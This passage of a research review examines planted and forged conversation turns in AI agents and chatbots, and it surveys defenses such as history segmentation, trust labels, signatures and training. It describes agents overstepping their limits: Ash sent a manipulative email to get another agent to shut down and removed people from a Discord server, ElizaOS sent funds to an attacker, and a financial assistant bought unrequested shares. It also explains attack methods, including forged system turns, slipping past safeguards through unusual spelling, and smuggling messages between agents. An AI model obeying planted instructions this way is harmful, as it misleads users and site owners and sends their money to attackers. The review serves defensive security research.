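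The jump from 1% to 56% overstates the effect of forgery, because the forged turns contained an extra instruction that the plain request lacked. A laboratory experiment by the same team offers a fairer comparison. They gave a simulated sales chatbot the same hostile instruction as a user message, a forged assistant turn or a forged system turn, and tried each version ten times on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. These are the average success rates for the five OpenAI models, when the chatbot's real instructions told it to refuse unrelated tasks:

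| Attacker's goal | User message | Forged assistant turn | Forged system turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Write computer code | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Post a malicious link in the company's Slack | 0% | 34% | 40% |

Kaya and colleagues put the advantage of forged history at a factor of three to eight, but it varied greatly between models. With the same standing instructions, the three Gemini models posted the link in every run even when the request was an ordinary user message, so forgery added nothing. At the time, Anthropic's and Google's interfaces also rejected additional system messages, so an attacker could forge only the assistant role. Several of Anthropic's newer models accept such messages, so a plugin that passed unchecked history to one of those models could lose that protection.

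Site owners had little chance of noticing any of this. The plugins' dashboards displayed the chatbot's original greeting even if the attacker had replaced it, and they left out every system message, real or forged. An owner who read the log would find a normal greeting and a visitor's question, followed by a strange answer. With three of the plugins, the owner could have found the forged turns in the model provider's logs, but would have needed a reason to look there.

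The study shows that outsiders could forge turns on thousands of live websites, but the forged turns stayed in the attacker's own conversation. An attacker could get free coding help at the website owner's expense or misuse a tool connected to the chatbot, but could not use forged history to change what the chatbot told other visitors.

Text that one visitor posts on a website can reach the chatbot that other visitors use. Fifteen of the plugins could copy a site's pages into the chatbot's context, including customer reviews and comments, and seven of them gave this text the "system" role, which would give a stranger's review the highest rank in the instruction hierarchy. Kaya and colleagues randomly sampled 100 online shops, found 36 with visible reviews, and asked each chatbot about a customer's complaint. Thirteen chatbots answered with details from the reviews, so a planted review could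 have reached the model by the same path. The researchers did not post hostile reviews on real sites.

The team reported the history flaw to the eight developers in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own servers. The developer of the second most popular one replied that some workflows depend on editing messages. That plugin remained vulnerable but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. Kaya and colleagues report no fix for the other six. In April 2025, the seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 websites. Their developers could also store the history on a server, or sign each message so that the software can recognize a forgery.

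### Planted rules in two group-chat agents

Patlan and colleagues tried cross-user poisoning on two real agents, Continua and ElizaOS, as well as in their simulated test bed. They added the agents to their own Discord server and controlled all the accounts involved.

Continua is an agent that joins group chats and performs tasks such as setting reminders. It has safeguards to stop one user's instructions from affecting another, but an attacker disabled them by getting the agent to write in an unusual spelling. The attacker then told it to include a particular link in reminders, and the agent later put that link in a reminder it created for another user.

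ElizaOS is an open-source framework whose agents can handle cryptocurrency. In one test, an attacker posted a Discord message that posed as an administrator's order to send money only to the attacker's address. The message also contained an invented exchange in which the agent followed the order. It ended with a harmless question about flowers, and the agent answered only that. Later, a different account on the social network X asked the agent to send 0.001 ETH to a specific address, and the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead. The Discord message affected a request on X because ElizaOS keeps one memory for all the platforms it uses.

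The house rule in the purchasing channel only supplied a detail that the office manager's request had left out, whereas the planted text overrode an address that the person on X had specified.

The transaction that Patlan and colleagues cite as the agent's transfer of "actual cryptocurrency" was on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value. The software might have made the same transfer with real money, but they didn't try it. An earlier paper, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), describes what appears to be the same demonstration, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

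Each demonstration shows a success but not the number of attempts it took. MURMUR's high success rates come from simulated workspaces without these products' safeguards, so they don't show how often attacks on the products succeed. ElizaOS blocks many simple injections and keeps the blocked attempts in its history. This seems to make the agent more resistant to later injections, so a long history can sometimes hinder an attacker.

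The demonstrations also do not show whether a subtler message would work. The text planted in ElizaOS was conspicuously forged, and the instruction to Continua sounded ordinary but came after the attacker had disabled the safeguards. The researchers did not test whether real group members would notice. In the ElizaOS case, a careful user might have noticed because the agent publicly named the attacker's address before making the transfer, but it confirmed the payment less than half a minute later.

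### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

In *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents running on OpenClaw. The agents had email accounts, memory files and access to private Discord servers. They were real software in a laboratory deployment, with unusually broad permissions and no tool restrictions.

A researcher proposed to an agent called Ash, which the researcher did not own, that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash, which used the open model Kimi K2.5, agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on a public website where the researcher could keep editing it. The researcher later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways.

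When the researcher reminded Ash to check the constitution, it followed the new rules. It tried to get another agent to shut down by sending it a manipulative email, and it removed people from the Discord server, including one of the researchers. It also sent other agents a link to the constitution unprompted and explained what the document was for. The case study does not document whether any other agent obeyed the rules.

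This attack is harder to filter than the house rule because the content behind a link can change after someone checks it. When Ash saved the document, it contained only harmless community rules, and the harmful ones were added later. If the guest contractor had posted a link to a "payment policy" at turn 3, the office manager could have read and approved the page before the contractor changed the account number.

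In the same study, a researcher also tried to get an agent to broadcast hostile instructions to other agents, using encoded text, instructions inside an image and fake system commands. The agent recognized and refused every attempt, including more than 14 variations of one technique. A friendly proposal to write rules together may be more effective than a message disguised as an official command. But this comparison rests on individual cases that differ in many ways, and the case study doesn't report which model the resistant agent used.

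Sharing information also helped the agents defend themselves, because the channel that spread Ash's constitution could carry warnings too. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Both used Claude Opus 4.6.

### Forged approvals and borrowed authority at Google

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers require confirmation before an agent uses a sensitive tool. In July 2026, Google disclosed a flaw in this confirmation step. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker who could insert events into the session history could forge a confirmation and run a tool without permission. The kit did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent or needed confirmation, and it did not compare the confirmed details with the original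 request.

If the buying agent in the purchasing channel had run on this kit and needed the office manager's approval for every payment, an attacker with write access to the history could have supplied that approval, possibly for a different account. The checks were missing from the kit's own code, so a model better at resisting prompt injection would probably not have prevented the attack.

Google rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The public entry doesn't explain how an attacker would get access to the history, which may depend on the application built with the kit. *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), the record of the same flaw in OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists version 2.5.0 as the fix.

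Pillar Security found a separate problem in how Google's developers used agents to manage the kit's public code repository. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a public-facing agent that read code changes proposed by anyone, then labeled and commented on them. More powerful agents started work only when a trusted contributor posted a comment that began with a trigger word. But the public-facing agent's account was also trusted, so an outsider who got it to begin a comment with the trigger word could start a powerful agent and give it instructions.

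The comment thread worked much like a shared transcript. The outsider's words had no authority in the original proposal but gained it when a trusted agent repeated them. The house rule might gain authority in the same way if the planning agent copied it.

Lisichkin tested the attack on a copy of the setup. The public-facing agent mostly ignored the first attempts, but complied when the hostile text looked like a normal step in the project's contribution guidelines. The attacker could then use the powerful agent's credentials to rewrite comments by the project's staff and post an automated approval. The thread would falsely show that a person had asked for a review and that the code had passed. The forged turns were meant to fool the people who decide whether to accept the code.

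The full attack ran only on Pillar's copy of the repository, so it is generous to call it the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system, as Pillar does. On the live repository, another researcher had made the public-facing agent repeat a harmless marker, which showed that outsiders could influence it. Google declined to pay a reward because a person would still have had to accept the malicious code, but it strengthened the repository's protections. Lisichkin also reported a related path through newer automation that could have exposed credentials, and Google had removed the affected workflows by early July 2026.

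### Conversations that the user doesn't see

One company runs all the agents in the purchasing channel. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what can happen when an agent talks to one that somebody else controls. The team built a financial assistant and a malicious research assistant and connected them through Agent2Agent, a communication protocol that keeps a session open so that each agent can refer to earlier messages.

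The user asked the financial assistant for market news, and it passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant sent extra messages in the same session. In one test, it asked a series of apparently harmless questions until the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, it persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not requested. The research assistant then delivered the news as expected.

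Unit 42 calls this "agent session smuggling". The extra messages appeared in a developer's view of the session, but an ordinary chat window would probably show only the final answer, so the user would not see them. The attacker must get the victim's agent to connect to a malicious one, and Unit 42 considers the risk lower when a single administrator controls every agent. Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol itself.

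Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes attacks on a sample application on Amazon Bedrock. In one, a user got a supervising agent to pass hostile instructions to a specialist agent, which then created a fraudulent refund request. The instructions took effect immediately, so the test provides little evidence about the risk from old messages. Unit 42 had not enabled Amazon's built-in protection against prompt attacks, and enabling it stopped all the attacks.

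### Evidence of criminal use

None of these works documents a criminal attack that succeeded through a planted turn. Unit 42 had not observed session smuggling outside its own tests. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation*, a security vendor's summary of Pillar's findings, reports no confirmed attack on a production system. Google classified the exploit for the forged-confirmation flaw as a proof of concept, a category for flaws with no known exploitation attempts.

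There are some signs that people outside these research teams have tried related attacks. Lisichkin sent Google a log of other people's injection attempts on the ADK repository. The published account omits their number and purpose, and at least one came from another researcher. Kaya and colleagues suspect that the most popular chatbot plugin's default instructions banned coding tasks because site owners had reported abuse. That abuse need not have involved forged messages, since a visitor can simply ask a sales chatbot for code.

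Counts of AI incidents can include researchers' tests as well as crimes. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on Pillar's demonstration, *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), so the number of entries doesn't measure criminal activity alone.

The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that they are rare. The plugin dashboards would not have shown forged turns, and Kaya and colleagues say the underlying flaw went unnoticed for nearly two years. Criminals may also have had little to gain so far, because a chatbot that can only write text is a less attractive target than an agent that can make payments. In April 2025, the researchers found only 144 chatbots with active tools among users of the most popular plugin, which was on about 7,600 websites.

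### Possibility and frequency

A demonstration can prove that an attack is possible with one success. To estimate how often it happens, one would need something like

expected successful attacks = N × a × p

where N is the number of vulnerable systems, a is the average number of attempts on each, and p is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. A single success establishes that p was above zero for one system under the conditions of the test. It provides no information about a, because the researchers themselves decided to attack.

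It usually doesn't provide a good estimate of p either, because researchers can keep changing an attack until it works and then publish the version that did. The stated aim of *Agents of Chaos* was to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate failure rates, and the paper does not record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them found a way.

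Kaya and colleagues come closest to measuring the other two quantities. They counted the websites that used vulnerable plugins, and their live test used a random sample. If the 300 sites were representative, the true share of chatbots that would have revealed their instructions was probably between about 68% and 78%. That figure applies to one plugin before its developer fixed the flaw, and to an attack that changed nothing for other users, so it can't be used as the chance that a planted turn will redirect a payment.

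Nobody has published a measurement of planted turns in deployed systems. Operators could start by saving the exact input to every model call and checking it for messages that nobody sent. This would reveal forged turns like those the plugin dashboards hid, but it would miss planted messages that someone did send, such as the house rule.

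## Trials of history segmentation

The buying agent could not have used the contractor's account if its input at turn 15 had left out turn 3. History segmentation tries to keep such turns out by giving each agent or task only the part of the transcript it needs. A person or program has to judge which part that is, and may leave the planted turn in or remove something the agents need to do their work.

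### Three ways to divide a transcript

Developers can divide a transcript by task or user group, so that an agent reads only messages from people working on the same task. A model can do the sorting, as in a trial by Patlan and colleagues, or fixed software can do it by account. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes the second option, which gives each user a separate context, memory and set of tool results. An attacker's messages can't change how fixed software divides the transcript, but the same software would break any task that two people share. In one of MURMUR's airline tasks, the customer has the travel dates and a companion has the payment information, so an agent that read only the customer's messages could not book the flight.

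Developers can also divide the transcript by agent, so that each agent's prompt includes only the parts they select. Agents may still pass text to one another through a shared memory or journal. In Slack's security system, the agent that directs an investigation chooses what to write in the journal, and every other agent reads it.

The remaining option is to isolate raw tool output. The main agent specifies in advance the information it needs, and a temporary agent reads the email or web page and provides the answer. Software then checks the answer before the main agent receives it.

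Agents in common use often do not segment their history at all. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation policy in the agents it examined. Successive tool calls in those agents share a single context. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that direct messages in OpenClaw may share the main session unless the operator sets up stronger isolation.

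A model that decides what may cross a boundary will sometimes be wrong. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested shared agents on information labeled with the tasks it was appropriate for and the users allowed to see it. Better system design reduced improper sharing, but even state-of-the-art models failed to reliably filter out inappropriate content or restrict information to authorized users. The benchmark measures accidental leaks, not attacks, but a model that sorts messages for security has to make similar judgments.

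### Task groups in MURMUR

Patlan and colleagues tested division by task as a first defense against cross-user poisoning. When a user first wrote to the agent, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether the message belonged to an existing task group or started a new one. From then on, the agent serving that user read only the messages and tool results of people in the same group. The agent itself appears to have been GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, which the researchers used for the comparison without groups:

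| Setting | Attack success with groups | Task success without groups | Task success with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 0% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 0% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| Airline | 0% | 46.7% | 44.1% |

Without groups, the same attack had succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 69.4% of cases on average. Once the attacker is in a separate group, the agent never reads the attacker's message while serving other users, so the fall to zero mostly shows that GPT-4o-mini kept the attacker separate from them. That was probably easy, because the message was a forged notice that set a rule for all users, not a contribution to one group's task.

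The changes in task success are harder to interpret. Success dropped by about three of the 21 tasks on Slack and changed by about one task in each of the other two settings. Patlan and colleagues attribute the losses on Slack and in the airline setting to sorting errors that kept users from context they needed. That explanation makes sense for the airline tasks, which two people share, but it fits the Slack tasks less well, because each has only one user, whose own messages stay available whichever group the classifier chooses. On Slack, the agent may instead have lost useful facts that it used to pick up from other people's tasks. With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

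Patlan and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the defense. One is that it does not stop an attacker who belongs to the group. The guest contractor is in the purchasing channel to help with purchasing, so even a perfect classifier would group the contractor with the office manager, and turn 3 would still reach the buying agent.

Sorting errors can also help an attacker. The classifier bases its decision on text the attacker wrote, so an attacker who opened with a question about another customer's booking might get into that customer's group. The researchers left such targeted attacks for future work, so the zeros don't show how the classifier would handle someone trying to mislead it.

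Finally, one person can carry out a Sybil attack by opening several accounts and using each to join a different group. Patlan and colleagues suggest stronger user authentication and limits on how fast people can send messages. A company that issues its own accounts is less vulnerable to this attack than a public Discord server.

### Separate model calls for two robots

Nagaraja and colleagues divided the input by agent. They replaced the single GPT-4o-mini call that controlled both kitchen robots with one call for each robot, containing only its own observations and state. Both robots still received the same task description, list of subtasks and shared memory, and a single planner still wrote the subtasks. The researchers put the false kitchen notice in Alice's observations and ran each setup five times:

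| Result | One shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Bob took a hostile action | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Attacker's goals that the team completed | 90% | 50% |
| Alice's hostile actions per run | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Runs in which the team finished its own task | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Bob had also joined the attack in all five earlier runs with a shared call. With those runs included, the difference is unlikely to be chance, though three runs against none could be. In a test with three robots and separate calls, neither of Alice's teammates took a hostile action.

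Separate calls kept the attack from spreading but didn't make the model better at resisting it. Alice still obeyed the notice and now did all the breaking herself. When both robots had the notice in their observations, Bob took part in every run, as he had with a shared call. It is unknown whether separate calls made the robots less useful, because the researchers didn't test them without an attack, and the difference between three completed tasks and two means very little.

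The attacker could also exploit the parts that stayed shared. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the planner read Alice's notice and added hostile subtasks to Bob's list. Bob ignored them and kept to his task description. Nagaraja and colleagues then tried 12 more elaborate notices. None of the first 11, tested once each, got Bob to break anything, even when the hostile subtasks had replaced the real plan.

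The twelfth notice presented the hostile action as a way to protect the food Bob was moving. After it worked in a trial run, the researchers repeated it five times. The false warning entered shared memory in all five runs and Bob's stated reasoning in four, but Bob acted on it in only one, a success rate of 20%. The paper also reports 0.10, the share of the attacker's goals completed (one of ten across the five runs).

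In that run, Bob broke the egg 13 steps after the food task was finished, when he had nothing else to do. Ending an agent's run as soon as its task is complete might prevent this. Giving each robot its own memory would block the attack more directly, but the researchers didn't test this and expect it to make coordination harder. Like the twelfth notice, the house rule helps the agent with its assigned job, because the buying agent has to pay somebody for the toner and the rule specifies whom.

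Separate calls alone would change nothing in the purchasing channel, because each agent already has its own. The company would also have to stop broadcasting every message to every agent. Slack does something close to this by replacing the message history with the journal and other summaries. A critic agent scores each finding by how well the evidence supports it, and over 170,000 findings, about a quarter scored below "plausible". Slack built the system to keep long investigations coherent and doesn't present it as a defense against planted turns. The critic could confirm that the contractor posted the rule without checking whether a guest may set payment rules.

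A system can also isolate a whole agent when it detects a possible attack. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compared two methods that do this with its own, which corrects the suspected agent instead. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy was 98.9% without an attack and 16.1% under attack with no defense. The two isolation methods raised it to 78.9% and 73.5%, and correction raised it to 98.6%. The paper attributes the isolation methods' shortfall to broken teamwork, but some of it may come from attacks they missed, since all the defended runs were under attack.

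### Keeping tool output out of the conversation

The most detailed trial of isolation concerns tool output. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, describe a system that stops fetched text from building up in the main agent's context. It works like this:

1. The main agent calls a tool and states which pieces of information it will accept back, for example a price as a number and a delivery date as text. It does this before it has read any of the output.
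2. A temporary worker agent reads the raw output. It has the list of requested fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the conversation.
3. The worker returns the requested values, and the software accepts them only if they are in valid JSON, a standard format for structured data.
4. The main agent continues with those values. The raw email or web page never enters its context.

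Two further parts deal with workers that need more tools. A validator, which is another model, checks any worker call that could change something, such as one that sends a message. It reads the user's request and the record of tool calls but none of the fetched text. If it refuses a call, a sanitizer deletes instruction-like passages from the output and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

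Wen and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The results with different parts switched on, alongside two stricter systems, were:

| Defense | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| Isolation alone | 2.19% | 56.10% | 52.61% |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 8.62% | 62.49% | 50.19% |
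| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.97% | 33.39% |
| IsolateGPT | 0% | 6.25% | 6.39% |

Isolation alone prevented most of the attacks, but it lowered task success when there was no attack by about seven percentage points, or roughly seven of the benchmark's 97 tasks. Adding the validator and sanitizer recovered that loss. Wen and colleagues say the full system slightly improves on an undefended agent, but the gain is less than one task, so it's safer to conclude that the full system didn't measurably reduce task success on this benchmark. It used 3.25 million tokens, compared with 0.82 million without a defense.

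CaMeL sends untrusted text to a model that can't use tools, and IsolateGPT keeps each application in its own sandbox. Both stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The trials used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model might cope better with such rigid systems, so the drop in completed tasks may be smaller today.

The format check on returned values is weaker than the paper's term "schema-validated" suggests. The stated acceptance rule requires only readable JSON, and a text field can contain anything. Attackers who knew this tried to pass instructions through the fields. Automated refinement of the attack raised its success rate from 0.78% to 2.06% overall, and to 6.94% on the banking tasks. A field can also hold a false value with no instruction in it. If the buying agent asked for an account number from an invoice, a criminal's account number would have the right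 format.

Wen and colleagues support their case for isolation with figures on when an agent first reads an injection. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time if the injection came with the first call, 15.38% with the second, 5.88% with the third and never with the fourth. They infer that early injections succeed more often because they have more chances to work. That is probably part of the reason, but tasks that fetch an injection early may differ in other ways from those that fetch it late. The zero for the fourth call might also be an artifact of how the researchers counted calls. If they counted the calls an agent actually made, a successful injection would usually have led to another call, so it would no longer have been in the last one.

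AgentSys would not have stopped the house rule, because turn 3 is a message from a participant and AgentSys treats the conversation with its users as trusted.

### Dividing the purchasing channel

The exposure formula gives a first estimate of what segmentation could achieve in the purchasing channel. With 12 later calls, each with an independent 5% chance of obeying turn 3, the chance of at least one success was about 46%. If only three later calls include turn 3, it falls to

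1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

But it matters more which three calls they are. Suppose the software sends guests' messages only to the planning agent, which writes turns 4 and 19 and, say, one of turns 10 to 13. None of those calls can pay anyone, so turn 3 can't directly cause a wrong payment. If the three calls included turn 15, the risk of a wrong payment would be 5%, the same as with no segmentation. Even in the first case, the planning agent could copy the rule into its notes and carry it across the boundary.

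The possible divisions would leave the buying agent with different information when it pays for the toner:

| Division | What the buying agent reads before paying | Is turn 3 included? | Legitimate context lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By task, with toner as a new task | Turn 14 | No | Supplier quotes, running total, later delivery date |
| By task, with all purchasing as one task | Turns 1–14 | Yes | None |
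| By agent, with guests' messages sent only to the planning agent | Turns 1–14 without turn 3 | Only if the planning agent repeats it | Anything useful a guest says |
| Tool output isolated | Turns 1–14, with fetched documents reduced to a few values | Yes | Details in the documents that nobody asked for |

The first division removes the planted turn but could cause ordinary mistakes. At turn 9, the warehouse employee asked for a later delivery. Without this request, the buying agent might have the toner delivered on a day when nobody can accept it. Without the running total from turn 8, it might also overspend. It would also have no account to pay, because only turn 3 named one. It would be good if the agent then asked the office manager, but a model might guess instead.

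If the office manager had written turn 3 instead, and the account had been correct, dividing the transcript by task would have removed that rule too. A planted rule works because it looks like a genuine house rule, which is supposed to carry over to later tasks. The company could put its real rules in the system context, where every agent would receive them, but someone would have to notice and add each new rule.

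Rewriting the history has the same difficulty as cutting it. The sanitizer that Yang and colleagues tested on MURMUR's Slack tasks left the conversation shared but removed local conventions from it. If it couldn't separate them from the useful content, it stored nothing. The agent could complete every later task in their experiment without the convention, so the results can't show how often the sanitizer would delete a rule that somebody needed.

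Some products exist largely to combine information from different sources. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) examines apps inside ChatGPT, which all write to one context. A user can ask ChatGPT to compare prices from a hotel app and a rewards app, which the paper argues would be impossible if each app's context were isolated. But because the apps share a context, the model has no reliable record of which app wrote what.

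Removing context can make an agent ignore legitimate instructions, and it can also make the agent easier to fool. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* describes an email saying that a department head has approved a refund. A system that cuts off all influence from outside text will ignore the approval even when it is real. The paper also reports that agents were more vulnerable to requests outside their remit when they lacked earlier interactions showing what the user normally allows. If the purchasing channel had contained a few months of payments to suppliers' usual accounts, the buying agent could have noticed that the contractor's account was different. Dividing the transcript by task would have removed those payments along with turn 3.

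## Trials of trust labels

Instead of cutting a guest's messages out of the transcript, a developer can attach a trust label to them. In the purchasing channel, turn 3 might reach the buying agent with a note that a guest wrote it. The effect depends on what acts on the label. If the label is only text in the prompt, the model can ignore it. Developers can also train a model to follow labels or build them into its calculations. Software outside the model can also check the label and refuse a payment regardless of the model's output.

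### Labels the model only reads

The simplest label is the sender's name in front of a message. In October 2024, Lee and Tiwari tested this against their self-copying attack on OpenAI's GPT models. Their software put each agent's name in front of its replies so that the next agent could tell those replies from a user's requests. Used alone, the label cut the attack's success rate by only 5%.

Adding a special symbol throughout agents' text stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari reworked the attack to hide the symbol. Combinations did much better. The symbol and the name together stopped all the attacks they tried, and the name plus a warning never to modify the user's instructions let through 3%. They wrote all these attacks by hand and cautioned that automatically generated ones might get past the labels.

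The symbol came from an earlier method called spotlighting. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), its inventors cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but noted that an attacker who knows a fixed mark can imitate it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found in *AgentArmor* that a version with delimiters around tool results reduced attack success on AgentDojo only from 41% to 23%. Developers still use such labels, and one defense in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, wraps everything an agent observes in delimiters that name the source.

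Even a label that the model takes into account may not help with the house rule. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* points out that current defenses look for instructions, but an attacker can plant a false claim instead. The label "guest" shows who made the claim about the account, but that helps only if the buying agent doesn't let guests decide where money goes.

Some systems base a trust label on the message itself instead of its source. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers on a model's attention patterns to score messages between agents on six qualities, including accuracy, relevance and clarity. The house rule is relevant and clear, and the model can't check its accuracy.

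### Accurate labels on hostile text

WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools, such as a checkout, to a visiting agent. A page often runs code from several companies, including advertisers, and the standard doesn't distinguish one company's code from another's. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, had the browser issue each piece of code an unforgeable credential for the tools it registered. Without credentials, hostile code managed to overwrite or remove another company's tool in all 20 attempts at each attack, but it failed every time when they were in use.

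The browser also gave every tool a trust label. In August 2026, the researchers reported how often injected instructions still made an agent call a malicious tool and leak data:

| Protection | Instruction in a tool's description | Instruction in a tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Labels, plus rules that strip text without reading it | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
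| Labels, plus a second model that inspects the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

With labels alone, 89% of the injections in descriptions and 48% of those in outputs succeeded, about as many as with no protection. Hostile code that registers a tool receives a valid credential, as any other code does, so the browser marked its tool as trusted. The browser also assigned the label before the tool produced any output, so the label couldn't account for that output. Lee and colleagues suggest that the misleading labels explain the rise from 69 to 71, but a difference of two could easily be chance.

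The inspecting model, which can't call tools, made the biggest difference, but the table covers only known attack techniques. When an attacker knew the inspector's instructions, 15 of 16 hostile descriptions got through, typically after one rewrite. The attacker moved the lure into the tool's name, which the inspector didn't check in time. All the agents used the same language model, which isn't named in the description of the setup.

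Another test by Lee and colleagues is closer to a shared transcript. An agent read a hostile tool's output on one page, then moved to a second page where the tool no longer existed. Removing the tool lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because its output was still in the conversation history. Likewise, closing the contractor's account would leave turn 3 in the purchasing channel. The full system, which also withdraws the trust labels from a removed tool's old output, cut the rate to 0%. The researchers credit withdrawing the labels, but the full system also included the inspecting model, so the test can't separate their effects.

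### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. If anyone changes the message, the code no longer matches. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the key sent exactly these words, but it doesn't prove that the words are true or that the sender had the right to give any instructions in the message.

*A2AS* (2025) describes a simpler code, a hash. Software computes the hash from a user message's origin and content and attaches it to the message, then rejects messages whose hash doesn't match. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) chain together the codes of successive entries, which exposes later changes to the record. They report detecting every attack in a set from six categories, with no false alarms. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security.

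Such methods address forged turns. For example, signed messages would have exposed the invented history that Kaya and colleagues sent to website chatbots. They would not help against the house rule, because the contractor really wrote turn 3 and the signature would be valid.

The difference shows in a test of four defenses by Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. They built a team of six agents that analyzed financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 attack texts for each. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the three. The rates by route were:

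| Defense | User's message | Tool output | Message between agents | Manipulation of the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the system prompt | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Plus signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Plus filtering at each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Plus tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Plus detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
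| All of them | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing cut attacks through messages between agents by 91% but made no difference to attacks through tool output or users' messages, the route the contractor used. Paul and Nandy state that all four defenses together reduced the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but averaging the bottom row over the 14 attacks gives about 3.2%, so one of the published figures must be wrong. They settled on the attack texts before the final tests, and they warn that an attacker who adapts to the defenses may do better.

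It isn't clear why signing worked so well between agents. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but in one of their attacks, an agent under the attacker's influence puts the instructions in its own reply, which it would sign as usual. The record of earlier contributors sent with each signature may have helped the receiving agent reject such messages. In the Google repository that Lisichkin studied, the danger was also that a trusted account repeated an outsider's words.

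### Labels built into the model

Training can make a label harder to ignore. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, added a role called "input" for untrusted data and trained models never to follow instructions inside it. They improved on an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, which also rewards a model for ignoring injections but penalizes it for moving far from its original behavior on the same inputs. Since the original model obeys injections, that penalty holds back the training. SecPO instead uses this target:

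behavior on an input with an injection = the original model's behavior on the same input without it

The researchers also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, another model made 240 attempts to find an effective injection. They ran this compute-intensive search once, on a small Llama model, and reused the results to train the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

An attacker then made up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The attack eventually succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the original Qwen model, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. SecPO also helped when the injected instruction concerned the same subject as the user's task, as the house rule does. In 481 such cases from another benchmark, the attack's success rate fell from 58.8% to 12.3%. The models did about as well as before on ordinary tasks.

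These results depend on correct labels. Chen and colleagues assume that the software tells the agent which text to trust and that the user is never malicious. They give "an email from someone you know" as an example of trusted input. In the purchasing channel, the contractor's message arrives with the role "user", so this training gives the buying agent no reason to reject it. If the software gave guests' messages the role "input" instead, the agents should ignore the house rule, but also the contractor's legitimate request to use a particular door for a delivery.

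Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, went further and changed the model's architecture. Their software gives every token one of four origin numbers: 0 for the system context, 1 for the model's own earlier text, 2 for users and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted material. The model combines this number with its representation of the token. It also uses the number in attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The attention score between tokens i and j becomes

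aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first term measures how relevant token j is to token i, where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens. The added term B depends only on where the tokens came from. Zhang and colleagues start B at a large negative value when token i comes from the model or a user and token j comes from untrusted text, and at zero otherwise, then adjust it through training. Because the model turns scores into weights exponentially, a B of −10, for example, would divide the untrusted token's weight by about 22,000 relative to the others.

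The researchers added these parts to four small open models. The attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, were:

| Version | Attacks like those in training | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Trained on the same data, no origin parts | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Trained with origin parts | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |

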